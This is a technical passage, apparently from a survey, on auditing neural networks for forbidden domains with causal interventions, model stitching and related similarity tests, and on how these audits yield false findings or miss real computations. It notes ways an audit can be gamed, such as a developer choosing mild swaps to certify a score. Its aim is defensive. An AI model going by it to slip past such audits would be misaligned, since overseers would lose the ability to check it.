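The test requires a written hypothesis precise enough to predict the output of every swap. Prakash and colleagues could write one because their stories had two characters, two containers and two drinks. When they added a third of each and stated who could see whom, none of their three models answered consistently well, so there was no successful behaviour to explain. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for how readers form beliefs from ordinary text, let alone for human psychology as a whole. An auditor can test pieces of the domain, but the score applies only to those pieces.

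The auditor must also choose a location, which in a language model means a layer, a token and a number of dimensions. The equality network's score fell from 1.00 to 0.57 between one layer and the next. The auditor can search every layer, as the belief study did, but trying more tokens and numbers of dimensions requires more searches and raises the chance that one succeeds by luck.

Writing the counterfactual inputs is often the most laborious part. Each pair must change the suspected variable while leaving the rest of the story coherent, and the auditor must know the correct output after the swap. Prakash and colleagues wrote new stories because existing ones rarely allow this. In one BigToM story, for example, someone opens a gate and causes a flood, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed. The pairs must also separate the forbidden variable from closely related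 permitted ones. In the bridge example, an auditor would want passages in which the bridge is unsafe but the reader believes it is safe. Without them, a network that tracks only the state of the bridge would pass every test for a model of the reader.

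## How causal tests produce false findings and miss real ones

Swapping internal states can show an auditor whether a change inside the network alters its output, which a probe can't. But the result also depends on the alignment map, which the auditor usually fits to the hypothesis under test. A flexible enough map can make a false hypothesis pass the test. A test can also miss a forbidden structure in the network because the auditor chose the wrong algorithm, location or inputs.

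### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues needed five conditions to prove that an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends, as with all possible texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
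- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the algorithm's outputs on ordinary inputs.

The proof uses the second condition, that no two inputs share a pattern of activations, so each pattern identifies its input. The map can therefore encode the value of the algorithm's variable *V* on that input in one coordinate and the input's identity in the others. An interchange intervention then combines the source's *V* with the base's identity. If the two inputs differ in *V*, no ordinary input produces that combination, so the map can assign it to any unused activations. The proof assigns it to activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, which exist by the third condition. Every intervention then succeeds, but only because the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

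Under these conditions, an unrestricted map could match a chess network both to an algorithm that determines whether the king is in check and to one that only rejects moves that expose the king, whichever method the network used.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To test whether training can produce one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can transform activations nonlinearly. On the puzzle about two pairs of objects, linear maps had found the two equalities in the first layer but largely failed to find them by the third. The nonlinear map scored close to 100 percent at all three layers, so its scores didn't show where the network computes the equalities. The most complex map scored over 80 percent even on a network with random weights.

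One exception was the hypothesized algorithm that copies the first object, which scored about 50 percent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small to extract the object's identity, although the activations seemed to contain it.

A second experiment used language models from the Pythia series, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduced two people, then said that one gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The hypothesised algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. All the models reached an IIA of 100 percent when their weights were random. A model with random weights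 can't identify the recipient, so the map must have learned to do so. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and a linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

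### What a linear map leaves out

Restricting the map to rotations, as DAS does, blocks this kind of memorisation but assumes that the network stores the variable along straight directions. In the Othello network, for example, a disc's colour is the product of *m*, which records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, and *t*, which records whose turn it is. Suppose a layer holds *m* and *t* in separate directions and a later layer multiplies them to produce the output.

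An auditor wants to replace the base's colour with the source's. Swapping *m* alone gives the right colour only if the two inputs have the same *t*, which is half the time if *m* and *t* are independent and evenly split. Swapping *t* alone does no better. Swapping both replaces the whole layer, which tests nothing. But if the auditor re-expresses the layer as (*m* × *t*, *t*) and swaps the first coordinate, the colour is right every time.

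An auditor who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but one who allows any map will find whatever variables the hypothesis names. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Nobody has a principled rule for how flexible a map to allow. The problem resembles the choice between weak and strong probes, but it is more surprising here because researchers turned to interventions partly to avoid it.

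### An illusion from an idle direction

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an illusion that Makelov and colleagues reported in 2024. It requires one direction in a layer that separates the inputs by some variable but has no effect on the output, and a second, dormant direction in the same layer that hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would change the output if it did.

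A two-unit example shows how a swap can make an unused feature appear to control the output. The first unit holds a feature *f*, but later layers ignore that unit. The second unit is always 0 on ordinary inputs, and the output is "yes" if it becomes positive and "no" if it becomes negative. An auditor takes a base input where *f* is −1 and replaces its coordinate along the diagonal between the two units with the coordinate from a source input where *f* is +1. The swap adds 1 to both units. The second unit rises from 0 to 1 and the output becomes "yes", so *f* appears to control the output even though it has no effect in normal operation.

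Makelov and colleagues regard such a result as unfaithful because the swap uses a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that this isn't necessarily a fault, since the direction in which a network really stores a variable may lie partly in a subspace that later layers ignore. Suppose that earlier layers write *f* equally to both units and the next layer reads only the second. A swap along the diagonal then changes the ignored unit too, but it changes the second unit exactly as a change in *f* normally would. The auditor can tell the two examples apart by checking whether the second unit varies with *f* on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues also argued that some illusions may come from how researchers evaluate swaps, and that whether a swap's effect counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causation.

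### Parasite features

The same check can help expose a related problem, in which both directions are active on ordinary inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues begin with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding one neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. But an alignment map can combine this neuron and the direction that controls verb number into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man would then turn "is" into "are", as though gender determined verb number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this kind of false match a parasite feature.

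Any linear swap of one coordinate has the form

new *h* = *h*(*b*) + [*r* · (*h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*))] *w*.

The swap measures the difference between source and base along the read direction *r*, then adds that amount of the write direction *w*. The two directions are the same in a rotation, but with other invertible linear maps *w* can point largely in a different direction from *r*.

The toy network shows this effect when its output depends only on the permitted attribute *a*. Let the output be the sign of the unit that holds *c* · *a*. The parasitic map puts *f* in one coordinate and *c* · *a* − *c* · *f* in the other. If a swap raises *f* from −1 to +1 and leaves the second coordinate unchanged, *c* · *a* must rise by 2*c*, which always makes it positive. The output then follows the source's *f* on all eight pairs in which *f* differs, whereas swapping the unit that holds *f* gives the predicted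 output on only four of them. If the auditor also includes the eight pairs in which *f* is the same, IIA is 0.75 for the parasitic map and 0.5 for the direct swap. When *c* is below 1, a plain 45-degree rotation also succeeds on all eight pairs in which *f* differs. At higher values, no rotation of a single coordinate can do so, because a rotation can't amplify the change made by the swap.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove when an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature. Let *k* be how far the swap pushes the activations along the direction that controls the output, per unit of difference it reads. It must satisfy

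(*m* + θ) / 2δ < *k* < *g* / *σ*.

Here the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of the midpoint, at least δ from it along the reading direction, and *σ* is the widest spread within a group. Along the controlling direction, θ is the distance from the midpoint to each threshold, where the output becomes fixed. The furthest that any ordinary input lies from the midpoint is *m*, and the smallest distance between an ordinary input and a threshold is *g*. The left-hand condition ensures that a swap between groups carries every input across a threshold, and the right-hand condition ensures that a swap within a group carries none across. Rotations need stricter conditions, including a wide separation between the groups.

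The researchers then looked for parasites in real models. They extended DAS slightly by applying a second linear map to two of the rotated coordinates and swapping one of the results. When they trained this map to make gender control verb number, it had strong effects in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, it shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs about 17-fold at the best layer, compared with about 8-fold for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the plain rotation did slightly better, at about 13-fold against 12-fold, so ordinary DAS may find parasites too. The researchers leave open what caused the result in that model.

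An auditor could reject the gender hypothesis on other grounds, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. The second experiment is more troubling because its hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for whether to carry a 1. If so, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The extended map could produce this effect, although plain rotations couldn't.

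Three checks suggest that the map had found a parasite. When the researchers removed its two directions from the model's processing, accuracy fell only to 98.8 percent, compared with about 99.1 percent when they removed random pairs of directions. They also moved prompts to every part of the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. The prompts with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. For ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, by contrast, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced their own verb form. Finally, the researchers trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Each map worked at least 96.6 percent of the time, although no sensible method of addition would use a carry in this way.

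These checks are evidence against the direction that the map found, but they don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the network, perhaps in nonlinear form. Similarly, an auditor who exposes a parasite feature for race in a lending network has eliminated one false finding, but still has to check whether the network actually uses race.

### Several explanations of one network

Causal tests may support several different algorithms for the same network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on functions of true-or-false inputs and exhaustively checked the possible explanations. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), several circuits (subsets of a network's parts and connections that reproduce a behaviour) made no errors, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms aligned with the same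 network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Researchers call this non-identifiability, because the tests can't single out one explanation. In a dispute over a prohibited domain, an auditor and a developer could therefore each present an algorithm with a perfect score, even though only the auditor's uses the forbidden variable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a milder version in language models. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task. Each model was given five tokens, a target, ten distracting tokens and then the first five again, and had to repeat the target. They drew the tokens either from one of four bands of words, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture, and extracted three circuits from each model for each condition.

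The 75 circuits differed in structure, and those for rarer words were larger, which could be mistaken for evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently. Connections found with one word-frequency band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands gave at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also worked. Repeating the extraction within a single band produced different circuits too, so much of the variation came from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another, and the tests detected the two mechanisms.

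Even if a developer shows that one circuit without any forbidden variable reproduces a network's behaviour, the full network may still use that variable along another route. When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each part in it, instead of only the connections the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

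### Forbidden computations that swaps miss

A reasonable hypothesis can lead an auditor to miss a computation. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 to judge whether "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" is true, where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. The network was right 99.7 percent of the time, but "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)" is true in exactly the same cases, so correct answers alone don't reveal which formula it computes. Swaps showed that it works out "*A* and *B*" first and then combines the result with *C*. An auditor who had considered only the second formula would have looked for "*A* or *C*", and failing to find it would not have shown whether the network computes "*A* and *B*".

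The choice of inputs can hide the same step. One location tracked only *C*, which equals the final answer whenever "*A* and *B*" is false, yet DAS seemed to find the final answer there, with an IIA of about 0.78. If "*A* and *B*" were the forbidden variable and were false in every audit input, an auditor could conclude that *C* alone determined the answer. Swapping "*A* and *B*" directly would reveal it, but only on inputs where *C* is false, because the answer is always true when *C* is true. Similarly, stories in which every character knows the truth don't test whether a language model separates beliefs from facts.

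Redundancy also causes tests to miss real representations. Suppose a network stores *f* in three places and outputs whichever value most of them hold. An auditor who replaces one copy at a time sees no change and concludes that none matters, although replacing two together would change the output. DAS can handle copies within one layer at one token, since a single direction can have components in all of them, but copies at different tokens or layers must be swapped together. The number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,920 attention heads has about 1.8 million pairs of heads and 1.2 billion groups of three.

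Some copies become active only after an intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that when McGrath and colleagues disabled important attention heads, other heads contributed more and partly made up for the loss. Researchers have seen similar backup heads in models that name the recipient of a gift. Compensation also weakens one piece of evidence against the carry variable, Llama's high accuracy after the deletion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have taken over.

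### Simpler maps and new inputs

One response is to penalise complicated maps. This would exclude the eight-layer maps that fitted untrained models, but it requires choosing a penalty. Researchers studying probes proposed several ways to balance complexity against accuracy and never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues admit that their results make the linear map look more trustworthy, because its score followed the model's performance during training, but say they can't justify this formally. A penalty would also do little against parasites, because the map that found the false carry added only three adjustable numbers to a rotation.

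Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In the gift task, nonlinear maps worked on new sentences that used the same names, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable.

Parasitic pathways can also work on new inputs. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that described some food or entertainment with two adjectives, then asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic control the answer and tested it on entirely new nouns and adjectives. Swapping topics made the target answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. Success on new inputs rules out memorisation, then, but doesn't establish that the model normally uses the pathway. A real mechanism can also fail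 to transfer, as the directions for tracking beliefs did between two sets of stories.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as a basis for computational explanation in *How causal abstraction underpins computational explanation* (2025). Sutter, Yao and colleagues cite them among researchers who call for robust and generalisable results. A defender of causal abstraction could answer the theorem by appealing to generalisation, since a map that has memorised every input explains nothing about new ones. This answer works for the untrained language models but not for the sentiment parasite, which made good predictions about swaps on new words. To exclude the parasite, the defender must also require that the variable influence the output when nobody intervenes.

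An auditor can use a more practical control from the addition experiment. Before trusting a map for a forbidden variable, the auditor can train the same kind of map for an absurd algorithm, such as one in which the topic of a sentence determines its sentiment. If the absurd algorithm scores as well as the serious one, the score is not evidence that the network implements either one.

### Sorting inputs by where the hypothesis works

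A hypothesis can hold on some inputs and fail on others, and an average score can conceal this. Li, Tan and colleagues propose sorting the inputs to detect it. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, then search for large groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They tried this on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, with texts that listed ten groups of items, such as a person, a container and a drink. The hypothesis was that the model answers a question by finding the position of the relevant group in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs were connected. Sorting the inputs showed that the hypothesis worked mainly for the first three groups and the last. Selecting inputs by this rule raised interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to 90 percent, and selecting them with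 a classifier that used the model's internal features raised it to 98 percent. An auditor who saw only the overall score might have rejected a mechanism that the model uses, or missed that it does something else in the middle of the list.

Sorting inputs can also make a poor hypothesis look good. A test on Llama-3.1-8B used DAS to look for a representation of the language spoken in a city, separate from other facts about the city. IIA was 14.3 percent overall but about 98 percent within groups dominated by English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities in a pair share a language, a swap shouldn't change the answer, so a map with no information about language could also pass. An auditor who sorts inputs needs to check that each group contains pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change.

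The auditor also has to supply the method's starting hypothesis. Repeated sorting did uncover missing steps in the logic task, working back from the final answer to "*A* and *B*" and then to *A*. Li, Tan and colleagues warn that large, accurate groups may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Certified scores

Researchers usually report IIA as a single number from a sample of swaps, and they often look at the results before deciding whether to run more. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces that number with a range that holds at a chosen confidence level, however often the evaluator checks and whenever they stop. For a sample size fixed in advance, a simpler bound suffices:

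number of swaps ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the margin of error and α is the chance that the range is wrong. A margin of 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes about 4,600 swaps. Asiaee's method that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than a simple version that also allows repeated checking. An auditor who searches many layers or components must widen the ranges to account for the number of attempts.

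The guarantee applies only to the stated population of inputs and swaps. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every remaining unit's activation had a fixed probability of being replaced by its value on another image. The score was how often the original and simplified networks gave the same answer.

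| How the units were simplified | Agreement, 10% chance of replacement | Agreement, 50% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Merged by fitted linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Kept those that varied most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Kept at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With the milder swaps, Asiaee could certify all three versions at 90 percent agreement, one of them after only 64 tests, but none qualified with the harsher swaps. A developer could therefore obtain a certificate by choosing mild swaps, so an auditor should fix the population of swaps before seeing any scores.

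An algorithm can also have a high certified average and still fail on the inputs that matter most. If a harmless algorithm predicts 99 percent of swaps correctly, the remaining 1 percent could include every input on which the network uses the prohibited domain. Asiaee's method lets an evaluator concentrate on suspected failures, then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original population. In one test, this roughly doubled the number of swaps needed to certify a good score, but it was more useful for finding failures.

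Asiaee distinguishes estimating a hypothesis's score from deciding whether the hypothesis captures the network's causal structure. The certificates cover only the estimate, so with enough swaps, an auditor could certify the score of even the map that made a carry change a sum by 7.

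## Comparing two networks by transferring activations between them

Causal abstraction requires a written algorithm, and nobody can write one for human psychology. An auditor may find it easier to train a reference network on the forbidden domain and compare the audited network with it. RSA and CKA make such comparisons, but neither shows whether a network uses the activations being compared. An auditor can test this by moving activations from one network into the other and observing the effect on the output.

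### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015, joins the first part of one network (the sender) to the last part of another (the receiver). Between them the auditor places a small trainable layer called the stitch, usually a linear map plus a constant. If *h* is the sender's activations, the combined network computes

output = rest of receiver(*T* *h* + *t*).

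The auditor freezes both networks and adjusts only *T* and *t*, usually to make the output correct. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls this approach task loss matching. If the combined network performs as well as the receiver alone, researchers have often concluded that the two layers hold similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to classify patches of plain colour. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitch on colour patches, with each colour standing for one digit. The combined network classified every patch correctly at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits. Other unlikely pairs also worked, at least at some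 layers:

| Sender | Receiver | Best accuracy after stitching | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Handwritten digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| Photographs (ten classes) | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clusters of random numbers | Photographs | 100% | 76.1% |

The last row involved no sending network at all, only random vectors grouped into one cluster per class.

These stitches work because the sender's activations already form separate clusters. The stitch only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label, whatever the cluster represents. When Smith and colleagues added noise until the random clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that it classified a 7 as an 8.

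A failed stitch proves little either. A network trained on photographs with misleading textures reached at most 49.2 percent when stitched into the ordinary photograph network. The sender may have separated the classes poorly, or training may have missed a map that would have worked. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that stitches can succeed from a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspected that stitches produce activations that differ from the receiver's normal ones at that layer but lead to similar results.

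On the toy network, whose hidden units hold *c* · *a* and the forbidden *f*, stitching avoids one fault of CKA. A stitch into the reference network can discard the first unit and pass on the second, which gives perfect accuracy for every *c*. But accuracy is perfect whether the toy network's output depends on *f* or *a*. Stitching into a reference network is much like training a probe that uses the reference's later layers, so it can show at most that the information is present.

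### Testing what the networks ignore

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that a better test should also depend on which input differences each network ignores. For every training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for the image. They then train the stitch on these synthetic inputs to make the combined network's output match the receiver's own. If the receiver relies on something the sender ignores, its output on the synthetic input will have little to do with the original image, and the stitch will work badly on real images.

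Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a sender that recognised images by the colour of an added pixel and a receiver trained on ordinary images. In the deep layers, the two networks scored as highly similar under ordinary stitching but only at chance under the new method. The stitch has to be trained to match the receiver's own outputs, and the method doesn't help if it is trained on the correct labels instead. They tested only image classifiers, and they note that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to check the results against.

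This test may be too strict for an auditor. Suppose the reference network infers race from postcodes and a lending network infers it from first names. Inputs that produce the same activations in the lending network could contain any postcode, so the two networks would appear dissimilar even though both contain a structure that makes the prohibited inference.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines stitching with distributed alignment search (DAS). Stitching replaces the receiver's whole state, whereas Model Alignment Search (MAS) replaces only a part that both networks are supposed to share. For two networks, it works as follows:

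1. Give each network its own rotation and scale factor, which re-express its activations as *k* shared coordinates and a remainder.
2. Choose a source network and a target network, which may be the same one, and run each on an input.
3. Replace the target's shared coordinates with the source's, keep the target's remainder, and reverse the target's rotation and scaling.
4. Let the target network finish, and compare its output with the output expected after the swap.
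5. Adjust the rotations and scale factors to reduce the error, averaged over all four combinations of source and target.
6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs for each combination, and report the lowest of the four scores.

If *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two networks' scaled rotations, *u* the shared coordinates and *r* the remainder, a swap from network 2 into network 1 is

new *h*₁ = *Q*₁⁻¹(*u* from *Q*₂*h*₂, *r* from *Q*₁*h*₁).

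Swaps within a single network make the rotation less likely to put irrelevant activity into the shared coordinates. Reporting the lowest score prevents a match that works in only one direction from passing. The method needs one rotation per network, so comparing ten networks takes ten rotations, while stitching them in both directions takes 90 maps.

Grant compared the methods on networks that had learned to count. Each network read between one and 20 items and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. MAS needed about four shared dimensions to transfer this behaviour between recurrent networks trained from different random weights. A stitch worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, whose output varies in only two dimensions. Stitching is easier because the map needs to produce only one workable state for each outcome, and it can use activity that doesn't affect the sending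 network's own behaviour.

### Networks that count in different ways

MAS gave a low score when Grant compared the hidden states of a recurrent network with those of a transformer trained on the same counting task. RSA and CKA gave higher scores than such poor transfer would suggest. A recurrent network carries its count forward from token to token, but earlier work had found that these transformers recompute it from the preceding tokens at each step, so replacing the transformer's state at one token doesn't change later counts. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar representations in all three pairs of larger, text-generating models it tested, but successful transfer during generation in only one pair.

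Grant also trained recurrent networks on variants of the counting task. One required the remainder after dividing the count by four, and another required the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. Using DAS, Grant found a single numeric variable in each network, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, which suggests that they represent numbers differently. Another network did chains of additions and subtractions while tracking the running total and the number of operations left. The counting network's count could be swapped with the number of operations left, but swapping it with the running total worked less well, even when Grant restricted the count and the total to the same range.

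All these networks model the same domain, number, so a low MAS score between networks with different tasks is not evidence that one of them lacks the domain. Before drawing conclusions from a low score, the auditor should check whether two networks known to model the domain can exchange states when their tasks differ as much as the reference and audited networks' tasks do.

### Toxic and nontoxic language models

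Grant's most practical experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model. Grant fine-tuned three copies on toxic text and three on nontoxic text, then had each continue a mixture of toxic and nontoxic passages. Each swap replaced the shared coordinates at every token up to a chosen point, and the target model then predicted the tokens that the source model had generated. The score was the share of tokens the target model predicted correctly.

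States transferred more successfully between toxic models than between toxic and nontoxic ones. But nontoxic models did not match one another significantly better than they matched toxic models. A toxic reference therefore helped identify other toxic models much more than a nontoxic reference would have. The comparison was easier than many audits would be, because all six models started from the same pretrained weights. Grant presents the experiment as a proof of principle.

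The score measures whether one model's state can make another write the same text, which depends on much more than toxicity. The toy network shows what can go wrong when the expected output is the one the source network produced. Suppose the toy network's output depends on *a* and the reference network's on *f*. MAS can put *c* · *a* in the toy network's shared coordinate and *f* in the reference network's, and use the scale factors to cancel *c*. Each network's output is then determined by the value transferred from the other, and all four scores are 1. MAS has matched *a* to *f* only because each determines an output with two possible values. Such a match is much less likely with long passages of text.

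An auditor can prevent this by basing the expected output on the value of *f* in the source input. The toy network that reads *a* then scores 0.5, while the one that reads *f* still scores 1. Grant used a similar method to transfer counts. However, the auditor's method requires labels for *f* and a prediction of how *f* should affect each network, so the auditor again needs a small written hypothesis.

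### Would another input's activations work as well?

A transferred state can also change the output by pushing the receiving network towards an answer, even if it carries no information specific to the current input. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, propose a control for this. They transfer a vector computed from the current story, then repeat the test with a vector of the same magnitude from a different story that has the same correct answer. They use the correct answer to set the direction of both vectors, so any difference in effect must come from something other than the answer or the magnitude.

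In one test, models judged whether actions in short stories followed a moral norm. Among three models from different families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), accuracy was 85.9 percent with no transfer, 84.9 percent with a vector from a similar story and 93.5 percent with the current story's vector, so the transferred vector carried something useful about the current story. Among three closely related models, a generic vector for the correct answer raised the odds of that answer about sevenfold, but the current story's vector did no better than one from a similar story. An auditor who compared the current story's vector only with no transfer would have mistaken a general shift toward the correct answer for shared content.

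The control's result also depends on the task. When the models had to choose the right ending for a story, the related models gained slightly more confidence from the current story's vector than from another story's, but their accuracy didn't improve. An auditor looking for a model of readers' beliefs could use the same control by substituting a state from another passage that has the same correct answer but describes a different reader.

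### Comparing families of variants

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without requiring anyone to identify it. They call this interpretive equivalence. Their starting point is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they approximate each set with variants of the network under study:

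1. Find parts of each network that don't affect its performance on a chosen task.
2. Make variants by altering those parts, for example by replacing their activations with ones from another input.
3. Draw two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and record whether a variant of network 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of network 2.
4. Do the same with the two networks' roles reversed.
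5. Repeat many times, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of draws in which the siblings were at least as close.

The distance between two variants is the error left after the best linear map from one set of activations to the other, taking whichever direction is worse. (The theory also limits how much the map may amplify its input.) The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1|.

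If the distances don't distinguish the families, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both about 1/2 and the score is about 1. If siblings are always closer, both are 1 and the score is 0. But the score is also 1 when *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is 0, which could happen if one family formed a tight cluster in the middle of a widely scattered one. An auditor should therefore examine the two shares separately.

### Six ways to recognise a permutation

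Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one by replacing each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list.

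They translated each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it to preserve the algorithm's internal steps. The 600 variants had two to six layers, differed greatly in width, and were all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. The score therefore reflected broad similarities between algorithms, even though the networks varied in design and all gave nearly the same answers.

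The second test used language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes solve this task with the same circuit, while Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of irrelevant attention heads with those from a sentence with the names swapped. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

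This agrees with the earlier findings, but the evidence is weaker than in the permutation test. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data, which could make their activations easier to tell apart. Two cross-family pairings, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, had unexpectedly high scores that Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain.

A third experiment shows that the same score can mean different things in different settings. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's prediction of ordinary text with its method for identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, slightly above the average for two sorting algorithms, although predicting text requires much more than grammar. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, both of which depend heavily on syntax.

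### What the alterations decide

Altering irrelevant parts lets congruity detect which feature a network's output reads, which CKA cannot do. Suppose the reference network has an extra idle unit that holds an unrelated attribute and is as strong as the toy network's *c* · *a*. If the toy network's output reads *f*, the auditor scrambles *c* · *a* in the toy network's variants and the idle unit in the reference network's variants. Only *f* remains intact in both families of variants, so the distances can't separate the families and the score is 1 for every *c*. If the toy network's output reads *a*, the auditor scrambles the toy network's copy of *f* instead, and the score is 0.

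But the result depends on the idle unit. The original reference network has nothing to scramble, so its variants are all identical and differ from every variant of the toy network. With exact distances, the score is then 0 even if both outputs read *f*. An auditor should therefore give the reference network a comparable amount of irrelevant activity, or compare only the parts that matter to the task.

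The auditor must also check that the altered variants still behave normally, because a network with redundant copies of *f* may still work after losing any one copy but not after losing all of them.

Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two algorithms is at most the sum of the spread within each family, the distance between the two networks' representations, and some error terms. If the alterations can change a network's activations a lot, this bound is loose, and similar representations are weak evidence that the algorithms match. The choice of alterations also sets how abstractly the auditor describes each algorithm. Sun and Toneva show that the auditor cannot avoid choosing a level of abstraction, because any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent under a sufficiently abstract description. A similar choice determined whether the clock and the pizza counted as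 one algorithm for modular addition or two.

Their theory assumes that the two networks perform the same task with similar outputs. An auditor could compare a language model with a reference network trained to answer questions about beliefs, since both can answer them. A network that designs bridges gives no comparable answers, so it doesn't meet this assumption even if it models its reviewers' beliefs internally.

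### When the audited network has only part of the model

A reference network trained on a whole domain will usually model more of it than the audited network does. Suppose a reference network outputs two independent forbidden attributes, *f* and *g*, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often. The table gives the results for three audited networks that hold different attributes and output whatever they hold. For consistency, all the networks also have equally strong idle units.

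| Audited network holds | Stitching into the reference, both outputs right | MAS, swapping only *f* | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* and *g* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *f* only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only a permitted attribute | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Stitching gives an intermediate score to the network that contains only half the model, but a poorly trained stitch could produce the same score. MAS detects *f* perfectly, because the reference keeps its own value of *g* during the swap. But the auditor has to know to test *f* separately, and there is no agreed list of parts for a full model of human psychology.

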